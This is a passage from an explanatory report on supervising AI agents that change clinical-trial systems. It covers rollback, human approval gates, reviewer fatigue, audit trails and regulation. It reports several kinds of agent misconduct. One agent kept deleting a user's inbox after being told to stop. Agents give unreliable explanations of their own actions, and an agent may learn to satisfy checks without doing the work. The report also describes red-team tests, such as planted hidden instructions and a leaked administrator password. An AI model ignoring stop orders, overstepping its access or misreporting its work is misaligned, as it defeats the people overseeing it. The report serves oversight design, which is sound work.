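The 2026 systems are designed more closely around that limit. Cordon's developers state that nobody can physically undo an external effect after release, so the software mainly checks effects before release. They ran it on 45 office, coding and support tasks that each contained a hidden risk, such as a secret passing from a log file into a message. Cordon stopped all 45 before any harm took effect, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The developers built the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon looks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how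 it would handle unfamiliar ones. Its rollback worked in five staged failures. After a crash mid-command, it flags the command for manual review because it cannot determine how much of the command ran.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the recovery software Atomix by giving an agent simulated shop tasks and making 30% of its tool calls go wrong, a far higher fault rate than a working trial system would have. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of the tasks with no leftover or duplicate effects, but more than four in ten were still unfinished or left such effects behind. Replaying the work from a saved checkpoint reached 53%, and a difference that small could be chance. Most other recovery methods managed 7% or less.

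### Whether easy undo loosens control

Even when a sponsor can reverse a change in minutes, it may be better for a person to approve it first. Patil and colleagues argue in GoEX that an agent should act first and let a person keep or undo the outcome, because people often find it easier to judge a result than to read the code or command that will produce it. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. But for an audit report, they allow that checking the process may be better, and a clinical trial has much more in common with an audit report than with a cake.

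Suppose an agent proposes ten wrong diary changes a year and a reviewer catches nine of them. If the sponsor drops the review because it now has rollback, all ten go live instead of one. Rollback would then have to remove 90% of the harm from each mistake just to keep total harm at its previous level. In the example amendment it removes far less than that, because the 360 prompts have already gone out by the time the team discovers the error on Thursday.

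The ability to undo an agent's work does justify more freedom when that work has had no outside effects. An agent that drafts diaries in a test copy can try five versions and discard four without needing approval for each one. STRATUS got its results this way, with at least one retry in more than 80% of problems. On a live diary, every failed attempt that lasted past 6 p.m. would reach participants. The reversibility rating in VITAL should therefore depend on what the action does to people and records, even if the software has an excellent undo function.

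Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed agents that run computer networks and cloud services, where rollback is routine. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents closer to changing configurations. They want each increase in an agent's authority to bring stricter requirements for release and rollback, along with independent checks. This is a sensible answer to the objection because it adds rollback to the requirements for write access without relaxing the others.

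A sponsor should also rehearse a rollback before relying on it. In a test copy with dummy participants, the team can let the agent switch all 40 sites, then time how long it takes to find and restore the 12 wrong ones. If the rehearsal takes two days, the sponsor should plan for two more evenings of unwanted prompts.

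## Human approval and audit trails

A person can check an agent's work before it acts, while it acts or afterwards. In the example amendment, the study manager could approve the list of sites before anything changes. She could watch the changes appear and stop the agent when she sees a wrong site. If she instead compares the new settings with the approval letters on Tuesday, 120 participants at unapproved sites will already have received Monday evening's prompt.

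Watching an agent helps only if it works slowly enough to follow and the person watching can stop it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. But the diary agent changes 40 sites in minutes, so a manager who takes a phone call could miss most of the run. An order to stop may also fail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A stop button should therefore disable the agent's account instead of sending the agent another message.

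Most research on approving agents' actions comes from software development, where coding agents ask for permission many times a day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that practitioners set limits beforehand, monitor the agent and review its work afterwards, and that how closely they look depends on trust, the importance of the task, the consequences and time pressure. A trial reviewer has more formal duties than most developers, but a late amendment would put her under the same time pressure.

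### Where an approval gate belongs and what it must show

An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until an authorised person accepts or rejects its proposal. Burugupalli and colleagues warn that a gate can come too early or too late. If the study manager approves the goal of implementing the amendment before the agent has chosen any sites, her approval covers whatever sites it chooses later. If she sees only a finished summary, she may be unable to tell that the agent never opened the approval letters.

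The best time for a person to approve changes to the diary is after the agent has drafted them and before any draft goes live. At that point, the site list is final and no participant has received anything. Messages to sites need separate approval, because nobody can take back an email that a coordinator has read.

The approval gate also has to pass VITAL's test of whether the reviewer has enough information, authority and time. Suppose the agent has drafted the daily diary for all 40 sites in a trial, and the study manager sees the question "Apply amendment to 40 sites?" with buttons to approve or cancel. She has the authority to refuse, and she has time because nothing is live yet. But she doesn't have enough information to notice a mistake, because the question gives only the number of sites, and that number matches the trial.

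A better screen separates the sites:

| | 28 sites with approval | 12 sites without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | Weekly diary to daily diary | Weekly diary to daily diary |
| Records affected | 28 diary settings and the edit checks for 280 participants | 12 diary settings and the edit checks for 120 participants |
| Evidence | A link to each approval letter, with its protocol version and start date | No letter for the amended protocol on file |
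| Uncertain | The protocol version on two scanned letters is hard to read | Letters may exist that nobody has filed |
| What nobody can undo | Prompts sent from 6 p.m. onwards | The same prompts, on a diary that the ethics committees have not approved |

The manager can now approve 26 sites, open the two unclear letters and reject the other 12. But ordinary software has to build this list from the approval records. If the agent builds the list, it will probably repeat its mistake and put all 40 sites in the first column.

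Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval screens show whether an action can be undone and distinguish what the agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. They also want people to be able to reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach, or reject the approach without rejecting the action. If the manager rejects the change at site 31 because it has no approval, the agent should not attempt the same change through a spreadsheet import.

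Many current approval prompts show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw an uninformative prompt, typically one that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

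Comparing the old and new versions may help reviewers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line differences in code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live configurations. The associations were modest, with rank correlations between −0.25 and −0.33, and may arise because careful people both inspect differences and review risky actions closely.

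### How the review load grows

The time that people need for review is:

review time = agents × requests per agent × time per request

Suppose each agent makes 40 requests a day, and checking one properly takes five minutes because the reviewer has to open a letter and compare it with the draft. For a fast reviewer, we can use the time measured in Yan's experiment, where participants who had to approve all 18 actions of a simulated agent spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action.

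| Agents | Requests a day | At 8 seconds each | At 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 3 | 120 | 16 minutes | 10 hours |
| 10 | 400 | 53 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| 30 | 1,200 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 100 hours |

One full-time reviewer can keep up with two such agents. With ten, the sponsor needs four or five reviewers, because a single reviewer would start approving each request in a few seconds. Keeping one reviewer costs less, and the rushed approvals are hard to notice because every request still has a reviewer's name next to it.

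Agents can save work overall and still be tiring to supervise. Wu and colleagues found that 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, who expected less routine administration but more monitoring and verification. They also expected to remain responsible for actions they delegated to agents. The study measured no effects, but if these expectations are right, a study manager who has eight seconds per request will be responsible for decisions she had no real chance to make.

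### How well people check

Automation bias and approval fatigue both weaken human review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and wanted to replace many of its permission prompts with an automatic check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic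 check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The result supports Anthropic's product decision, and the company published it in a blog post without the full data. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not damage anything of theirs. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since hasty testers could have got through more of them. Even so, a trial sponsor would need very good reasons to assume that its own staff catch most errors.

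Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence about how carefully users read the prompts, because most requests are harmless. If 1% of an agent's requests were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%.

Yan's preregistered experiment found better but still weak checking. It had 113 participants from outside the software industry, and 7 of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They may have found some of the rest acceptable, since 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan worked alone without access to an ethics board, and the simulated day put nobody's money or data at risk.

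In the developer survey, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The rate was 61% among people who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be chance. Knowing about the risk didn't seem to help either, since 70% of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more of these approvals than the rest for six of the seven kinds of action.

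The data are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers and discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions as careless, duplicate or otherwise unusable. Heavy users may also both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For a sponsor, the finding about careful code reviewers matters most. A data manager who carefully checks a finished diary may still approve the agent's access requests without scrutiny while it builds the diary.

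### Fewer gates, or approval for every change

The case for approving every change is that nobody can list the dangerous ones beforehand. Even entering an approval date can start daily prompts if other software acts on the date. A reviewer who sees every change might catch an error that no risk assessment predicted. If each site needs a separate approval, the reviewer also has to consider site 31 by itself instead of accepting it as one line among 28.

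The argument for fewer approval gates is that reviewers become less attentive as they review more requests. Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. If an agent makes 400 requests in a day, a reviewer who sees all of them might catch 5% of the harmful ones. If a rule sends her only the 40 most consequential and lets the others through, she might catch 17% of the harmful ones she sees. The shorter list prevents more harm only if it contains more than 5 ÷ 17, or about 29%, of the harmful requests. A sensible rule should achieve this, but one that treats approval dates as clerical could fall far short.

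People also seem to engage more with some kinds of request than with others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach, not because of safety concerns. But they have to read a plan to reject it, and in the diary case a reader could see the error because the plan covers 40 sites.

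Yan's results suggest that fewer requests do not necessarily produce more careful answers. One group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the other group. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test that explanation. The comparison is also not fully randomised, because Yan assigned some late participants only to the rule-writing group.

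On balance, the evidence favours requiring human approval at a few points, just before effects that cannot be undone, and showing the reviewer enough information to decide. For the diary, a person would approve the drafts before they go live and any email before it goes to sites. The agent can work in the test copy without approval, and someone can check a sample of that work afterwards. This arrangement relies on coded constraints to catch routine errors, and regulators may require more review for some records.

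A sponsor can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors, as Anthropic did. It could put ten wrong drafts among a few hundred correct ones in a test copy and count how many of the wrong ones the study manager rejects. If she rejects only two, her approval is a weak safeguard, and the sponsor can shorten the list or improve the screen before the agent touches the live trial. The sponsor should not blame her for a poor result, because most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment would have failed too.

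### What the audit trail must hold

For an agent, an ordinary audit trail of changed values leaves out most of what an investigator would want to know. Suppose the agent drafts the daily diary for all 40 sites and the study manager rejects 12 of the drafts. A useful record would include:

| What to record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and who gave it | "Implement the amendment", study manager, Monday, 09:01 | Whether the request was ambiguous |
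| Versions of the model, its prompt and its tools | Prompt version 14, changed on Friday | Which other work may have the same fault |
| Sources read | The amended protocol, but no approval letters | Whether the agent had the facts it needed |
| Tool calls, with inputs, results and retries | 40 drafts requested and saved | What the agent did, whatever it reported |
| Blocked actions | One request to email the sites | Whether the agent is pushing against its limits |
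| The approver, the decision and the screen she saw | 28 accepted and 12 rejected, after 25 minutes | Whether the review was real |

An ordinary audit trail would miss the blocked email because no data changed. The approval screen is worth keeping because it shows what the person agreed to. Approving "Apply amendment to 40 sites?" is a different decision from approving a list that marks 12 sites as unapproved. Burugupalli and colleagues also recommend recording the agent's intermediate plans, its errors, and any later actions that followed from its output. They advise designing this logging before the agent goes into use.

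Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. In a trial, the log also needs protection. If it stores everything the agent read, it contains participants' data, and if the agent had access to treatment assignments, anyone who opens the log could break the blinding.

The agent's own explanation belongs in the record, but like the Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked", it is weak evidence of the cause. The model writes the explanation without looking up a record of the computation that produced its choice of 40 sites. It might claim to have checked the approval letters when the list of sources shows it never opened them. Notes the model wrote before acting are somewhat better evidence because they could have influenced the action, but they can also omit the real cause.

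An experiment is a more informative way to find out why an agent acted as it did than asking the agent. The team can rerun the task in a test copy of the system, with the same model and prompt versions, and change one thing, such as replacing "implement the amendment" with "implement the amendment at sites with approval". If the agent chooses 40 sites in nine of ten runs with the first wording and 28 sites in all ten runs with the second, the wording was probably the cause. The team can do this only if the log recorded the exact versions and inputs.

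### ClinGuard

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a system that combines gates, escalation and an audit trail. They designed it for hospital coordination, such as moving a patient from hospital to a nursing facility, and have not applied it to clinical trials. In their design, a language-model agent drafts each action but has no power to carry it out. A separate program, the sentinel, checks the draft at five gates:

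1. whether the agent may see these data and propose this action;
2. whether each claim points to a source;
3. whether the action meets the institution's policies and prerequisites;
4. whether the proposal is complete and consistent;
5. how risky it is, who is responsible for it, and whether someone must sign.

A draft stops at the first gate it fails. The sentinel can approve it, return it for revision, veto it, or escalate it to a named person. For low-risk administrative work, the sentinel generally returns a draft for revision rather than blocking it. For urgent or irreversible work, it applies stricter limits and sends exceptions to a more senior reviewer. In the amendment example, the second and third gates would be the useful ones, because a draft for site 31 would need to cite an approval letter for the right protocol version.

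The sentinel consists mostly of fixed rules that people write and version. If it cannot write to its log or confirm which policy version applies, it authorises nothing. This is safe, but it means that a fault in the sentinel halts the work. ClinGuard also lowers an agent's autonomy automatically if near-misses or delays increase. It raises an alarm if the sentinel starts approving everything, since the agent may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work. A sponsor could sensibly apply the same alarm to a human reviewer who has not rejected anything for a month.

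To reveal tampering, each log entry includes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the entry before it:

hₙ = hash(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator with enough access could still replace the whole log and the program that checks it, so Wu, Nagori and colleagues also require the hospital to publish the latest fingerprint to an outside witness at intervals.

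The tests so far are narrow. The researchers took 300 proposals based on synthetic or past patient records, introduced five kinds of fault into each, such as an invented policy number or an outdated record, and checked whether the right gate caught each one. ClinGuard intercepted 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in the real ones. The checks took less than 1% of processing time. But the researchers derived the faults from the gates' own rules, so the test shows that the gates work as designed but gives little evidence about errors that nobody planned for.

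More seriously, no proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the results cannot show whether ClinGuard lets good proposals through. Nobody has used it in live care, and the connection that would write to a commercial health-record system does not exist yet. The team plans a randomised trial at Duke Health. Three of the five researchers have applied for a patent on the methods.

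### Whether a second model is an independent check

If people check badly and ten agents need four or five reviewers, a second model is an obvious substitute. In Anthropic's experiment, an AI classifier blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session ran. The classifier at first missed 12% of deliberate attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after improvements.

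A second check adds most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The chance that checks A and B both miss a fault is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

In Anthropic's data, the testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5.2%). People were therefore worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed, perhaps because some commands look harmless to both. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Two copies of one model would probably miss more of the same commands than a person and a model do.

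In the example amendment, a reviewing model with the same instruction could repeat the misreading. Anthropic designed its classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. A diary switch is none of these in software terms, so a similar check would probably allow it. The sponsor can make the second check more independent by giving the reviewing model different evidence and a different question. If the model receives only the 40 approval records and has to list the sites without a valid letter, it cannot copy the first agent's interpretation of "implement". But for a question that simple, an ordinary rule is cheaper and more reliable.

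A model that detects a problem protects the trial only if the action then stays blocked or the person who receives the warning has a reason to take it seriously. In one group of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the 18 actions first, let 8 go ahead, and referred the other 10, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The participants still approved 46% of the overreach, and the group did no better than the people who had reviewed every action themselves.

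Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that automated reviewers should supplement expert judgement, not replace it, when an agent's output influences clinical development. Despite its favourable results, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at a customer company who runs three or four agent sessions at once with the automatic check, but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams. A live diary affects 40 sites and 400 participants, so changes to it warrant the same individual review.

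## What regulators require and how an agent is validated

If an agent switches on the daily diary at a site that has not approved it, the sponsor is responsible for the mistake. Under EU law, the sponsor remains ultimately responsible for participants' safety and the reliability of the data even when another company does the work, and it is unlikely to get more leniency for work it gives to software. The sponsor also has to validate its systems, which means showing inspectors documented evidence that the systems do what their intended use requires. The main binding rules for trial software are older than AI agents, so sponsors have to work out how those rules apply to agents.

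### Laws that bind the sponsor

In the United States, the main law on electronic trial records is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1997. It sets the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. Several controls in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* affect an agent directly.

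| Part 11 requires | What this could mean for the diary agent |
|---|---|
| Validation of accuracy, reliability and consistent intended performance | The sponsor's tests include the agent, because it now creates some of the records |
| Access for authorised individuals only | A named person answers for the agent's account |
| An audit trail that records actions independently and never hides earlier values | The diary system writes the log, and the agent cannot edit it |
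| Checks that enforce the permitted order of steps, where appropriate | Software blocks the switch until the site has approval |
| Checks on who may sign or alter a record | The diary system rejects the agent's request to publish |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, because Part 11 does not mention AI. Part 11 does give a legal basis to two guardrails that might otherwise look optional, since the approval rule checks the order of steps and a scoped permission checks authority.

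Part 11 is clearest about signatures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an electronic signature belongs to one individual, only that person may use it, and nobody may reassign it. An agent therefore cannot sign for the study manager. If she approves 28 diary drafts in one sitting, she has to enter at least two components, such as a user name and password, for the first signature and at least one of them for each of the other 27. If her browser has saved the password and the agent controls the browser, the software would accept the agent's signatures as hers, but they would still violate Part 11.

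In the EU, Regulation 536/2014 requires sponsors and investigators to follow the protocol and the principles of good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials. The EU AI Act also applies to some agents. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are mainly AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. These duties probably do not cover the agent in the example amendment, because configuring a trial's diary is not a listed use. An agent that recommends doses for individual patients could count as a medical device and fall under the stricter rules.

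The AI Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A vendor might claim this exemption for a trial agent, but it is debatable whether a commercial product for running trials has research as its sole purpose. An amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). A lighter duty, to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, has applied since August 2026 and would matter for an agent that chats with participants.

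According to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), a joint group of European medicines regulators asked European Commission staff in June to analyse what the amending law meant for medicines. The minutes also describe a proposed Biotech Act, still being negotiated by Parliament and the Council, with an article on AI in clinical trials.

### Guidance that inspectors use

Guidance does not bind a sponsor as a law does, but a sponsor that ignores it may be unable to use its data. The most important example is ICH E6(R3), which says an amendment should go live at each site only after approval. ICH published it on 6 January 2025, with EU adoption set for 23 July, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Understanding ICH E6 (R3) Good Clinical Practice and Computerised Systems*.

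The data governance section of E6(R3) covers data from entry to final analysis. Sponsors have to validate their trial systems, keep an audit trail, list the people who may change data, and preserve the blinding. The effort should be proportionate to the risk to participants and the importance of the data. Sponsors should also plan their reviews of audit trails, according to *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*. Someone should therefore read the diary agent's log on a schedule as well as after a complaint.

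EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026) warns that if a sponsor cannot show that a system was validated, inspectors may recommend that EMA disregard the affected data when it decides whether to approve a drug. The notice followed inspections in which some sponsors could not produce adequate records of testing. A sponsor may rely on a vendor's tests if it has assessed them as adequate, but it must give inspectors access to the documents.

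EMA also tells sponsors not to use a system if its vendor refuses the necessary access, no matter how many other sponsors use it or how long it has been on the market. The notice does not discuss language models, but this rule could be difficult to meet for agents, because the company that sells the agent often gets the language model from another company. A sponsor should ask before buying which of each company's test records an inspector could see.

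The older EMA guideline on computerised systems, from 2023, applies to any system that could affect participants' protection or the reliability of trial data, including a symptom diary. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include simple if-then rules. Its annexes cover least privilege, separation of duties, individual accounts and change control (assessing and documenting each change to a system). The guideline treats validation as continuing from a system's design until its retirement, so a single round of tests before launch is not enough.

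In January 2026, EMA and the FDA jointly published guiding principles for AI in drug development (EMA, 2026). The principles are not legally binding and apply from early research to safety monitoring after a drug goes on sale (Osborne Clarke, *Life Sciences and Healthcare*). Burugupalli and colleagues, who developed the VITAL framework, read them as support for defining exactly what a system is for, matching validation to risk, monitoring the system in use and controlling changes. This outline is sound, but it is not detailed enough for a study manager to derive a test plan from it. At a meeting in February, drug companies asked for templates and checklists, and regulators replied that very detailed rules might not be feasible.

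European regulators are preparing more specific guidance. In June, they expected a mature draft of an annex on computerised systems in trials by late 2026 and planned a workshop on AI in clinical development for early 2027. Pink Sheet's *AI/ML In Clinical Trials* reports that sponsors in Britain must include details of their AI in the dossier they send before an inspection. A sponsor therefore needs an up-to-date list of its agents, including any that a vendor has added to existing software.

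### Manufacturing rules and the Purolea letter

Two documents that often come up in discussions of AI in trials cover drug manufacturing. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) governs factories and their records, so it would apply to an agent that helped make the trial drug but does not apply to a diary change.

Under PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, a planned addition to the European GMP guidelines, companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The same applies to any other model that may give different outputs for the same input. In less critical work, qualified people have to make sure that the outputs suit their purpose.

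That position may soften. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in the summer of 2026 on whether guardrails could make generative AI acceptable. EMA asked experts what evidence would show that a guardrail is reliable, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of guardrails and oversight. EMA first expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, then moved the date to early 2027. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

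The second document is a warning letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). FDA investigators visited this Michigan maker of homeopathic products in October 2025 and found insects and filth in the building. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. When investigators pointed out that it had never validated its manufacturing process, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because the requirement had never appeared in its AI agent's output.

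The FDA's letter cited the company for failing to review the documents the AI wrote. If production resumes, an authorised person from the company's quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent" that helps with manufacturing compliance. The agents in this case only wrote documents and gave advice. The letter mentions no agent that changed a live system, and the case did not involve a clinical trial.

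How much review the FDA wants is open to dispute. Read literally, the letter requires a person to clear every output, including each answer in a chat. A narrower reading is that the quality unit's existing duty to approve procedures and specifications written by people also covers AI-written ones. The narrower reading is more persuasive as a general rule, because the letter addresses one company with very poor controls. But a manufacturer that relied on that reading to skip reviews would be taking a considerable risk.

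The European draft is more flexible and lets a company test a model less if a person checks the output, but the company must then monitor how consistently that person performs. Every output may need to be checked, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

Reviewing outputs one at a time can still miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Each rating looked reasonable, and staff approved them all. Only when the team compared ratings by site did it find that one packaging site had never received a high rating. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile", which didn't appear in the packaging site's reports. Bhandari sells compliance advice and gives no figures,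 but the comparison he recommends takes little effort and would work in a trial too. A study manager could approve each diary draft and also check once a month whether the agent treats some countries' approval letters differently from others.

### Where scripted tests stop working

Companies have traditionally validated trial software with scripts. A tester enters a missed diary day and records a pass if the system sends one query. This works because ordinary software does the same thing each time unless somebody changes the software or its data.

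An agent may take a different path on each run, even with the same instruction. It might open the approval letters first in one run and check the CTMS dates first in the next. Both routes can be correct, so a test script that requires one exact sequence will fail some correct runs. A script that checks only the result can pass faulty ones. For example, if all 40 sites in the test trial have approval, an agent can pass without ever looking at the letters.

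Scripts still suit ordinary software that behaves predictably, such as the rule that blocks unapproved sites and the permissions on the agent's account. A script can also compare the final diary settings with a correct list after each run. To validate the agent itself, the team has to repeat the task many times under varied conditions and examine the steps as well as the result. Burugupalli and colleagues call the full sequence of steps a trajectory and argue that a sponsor should validate trajectories along with outputs.

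### VITAL's controls, tests and evidence

In VITAL, the team first defines what the agent is for and rates its risk. The team then puts eight controls in place, tests the agent's behaviour and documents the evidence. The controls could apply to the example amendment as follows.

| Control | In the example amendment |
|---|---|
| Quality and governance system | Named people approve the agent, supervise it and take over when it stops |
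| Data governance and integrity | The approval letters are complete and current, and the agent cannot alter them |
| Agent design controls | The agent can write drafts for 28 sites and nothing else |
| Verification and validation approach | The team sets its pass marks before it sees any results |
| Traceability of system behaviour | The log shows which letters the agent opened |
| Operational monitoring and change control | Somebody counts the sites on an unapproved diary every day |
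| Third-party and supplier management | The sponsor knows which companies supply the model and the tools |
| Transparency and auditability | An outsider can work out why site 31 changed |

Existing guidance already covers much of this. Burugupalli and colleagues compared seven groups of regulations and standards and found fairly strong coverage of intended use, data governance and change control, but weaker coverage of how to limit an agent's actions and reconstruct its intermediate steps. VITAL is meant to fill this gap with five areas of behavioural testing. The tests in this table are examples for the diary agent.

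| Area | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | Say only "implement the amendment" and see whether the agent looks for approvals before it chooses sites |
| Tool use and execution | Leave an administrator's password in a settings file and see whether the agent uses it |
| Retrieval of information | Include a letter for the old protocol and another with a hidden instruction to approve every site |
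| Coordination | Have one agent tell another that the amendment is approved, but omit the list of sites |
| Human-agent interaction | Press stop after the tenth site and check that the eleventh does not change |

The team then assembles ten kinds of evidence. Five set out the plan: what the agent is for, who is accountable, which data it uses, how its design limits it, and how the team will test and retest it. A sixth holds the test results, including failures and departures from the plan. The other four, which cover the agent in use, are a specification for logging, a specification for making its actions open to review, a monitoring plan, and a register of outside suppliers. An inspector should be able to start from a claim such as "the agent cannot publish", find the test that supports it, and see which version of the system the team tested.

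A sponsor might produce all ten documents for an agent that fails one run in ten by setting a low pass mark. The draft Annex 22, although it applies to manufacturing, guards against this by requiring a model's pass mark to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. To apply that rule to the diary, the sponsor would first have to measure how often its own staff switch on the wrong site, and few sponsors are likely to have that figure.

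### VITAL applied to slow enrolment

One of VITAL's four worked cases is a system that helps a trial recover from slow enrolment. It forecasts how many participants each site will recruit, looks for the causes of a shortfall, and recommends a remedy, such as giving a site extra support or opening new sites. It cannot carry out the remedy itself. VITAL still rates it High, partly because a bad recommendation could delay the right remedy or change who gets access to the trial.

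The controls include a list of approved data sources and limits on how old or incomplete the data may be. A person has to approve any remedy. The tests cover the forecast, the explanation and the recommendation separately.

Testers can check the forecast against a completed trial. They give the system only the data available at the end of March, ask it to predict enrolment in June, and compare the prediction with actual enrolment. They also count both false alarms and missed problems, because a system that warned about every site would never miss a failing one but would be useless.

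The system's explanation needs a different test from its forecast. Suppose a site screens 40 volunteers and enrols only four. The system might attribute the low enrolment to the site's staff when the cause is a strict eligibility rule that excluded the other 36. Burugupalli and colleagues warn of this kind of error, which is hard to spot because the forecast can be right even when the explanation is wrong. Testers can build artificial trials with a known cause, make some reports missing or contradictory, and check whether the system still finds the cause.

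The recommendation is the hardest part to validate. Past data show what happened after the remedy the team chose, but not what would have happened after another one. VITAL relies on expert judgement here, and experts can disagree about how to rescue a trial.

This case is an illustration, and Burugupalli and colleagues publish no pass rates for it. Two of the other three cases describe existing AstraZeneca systems, but outsiders cannot check them either because of the company's confidentiality rules. The researchers acknowledge that the cases show how to apply VITAL but not how well it performs. Nobody has yet compared trials that used VITAL with trials that did not, so there is no evidence that it reduces harm. In a planned evaluation, the researchers may measure how many known faults the tests detect. They also suggest changing parts of a system without telling assessors whether each change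 should matter, to see if VITAL requires more testing only when the risk has risen.

### What a clean set of tests can prove

Suppose the team runs the diary agent 300 times in a test copy and it never switches on an unapproved site. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The exact bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

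p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, p is 0.99%. The team can rule out a failure rate much above 1% at the usual confidence level, but it cannot claim that the agent is safe in 99.9% of runs.

| Runs | Upper bound if none fails | Upper bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the sponsor uses the agent and what a failure does. A sponsor that makes 50 such changes a year, each with a 1% chance of failure, has a 39% chance of at least one failure. If each failure starts daily prompts for 120 participants without approval, most sponsors would want a lower bound or another guardrail. For an agent that drafts internal summaries, the same bound might be acceptable.

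The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and representative of real use. Teams can easily break the first assumption by accident. Suppose they write ten versions of the task and run each one 30 times. If a failure depends mostly on the wording or the documents, the 30 repeats add very little, and the team has effectively tested about ten cases. Ten cases without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Writing 300 different cases would be much better, though it takes far longer than repeating ten.

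Representative test cases should include the untidy ones staff handle, such as scanned letters in several languages, blank dates, a central committee that covers five sites, and an approval that takes effect the next day. Even 300 successes on tidy records would tell a team little about how the agent will perform in the live trial. Rare but dangerous cases need their own tests because a random sample may contain none of them.

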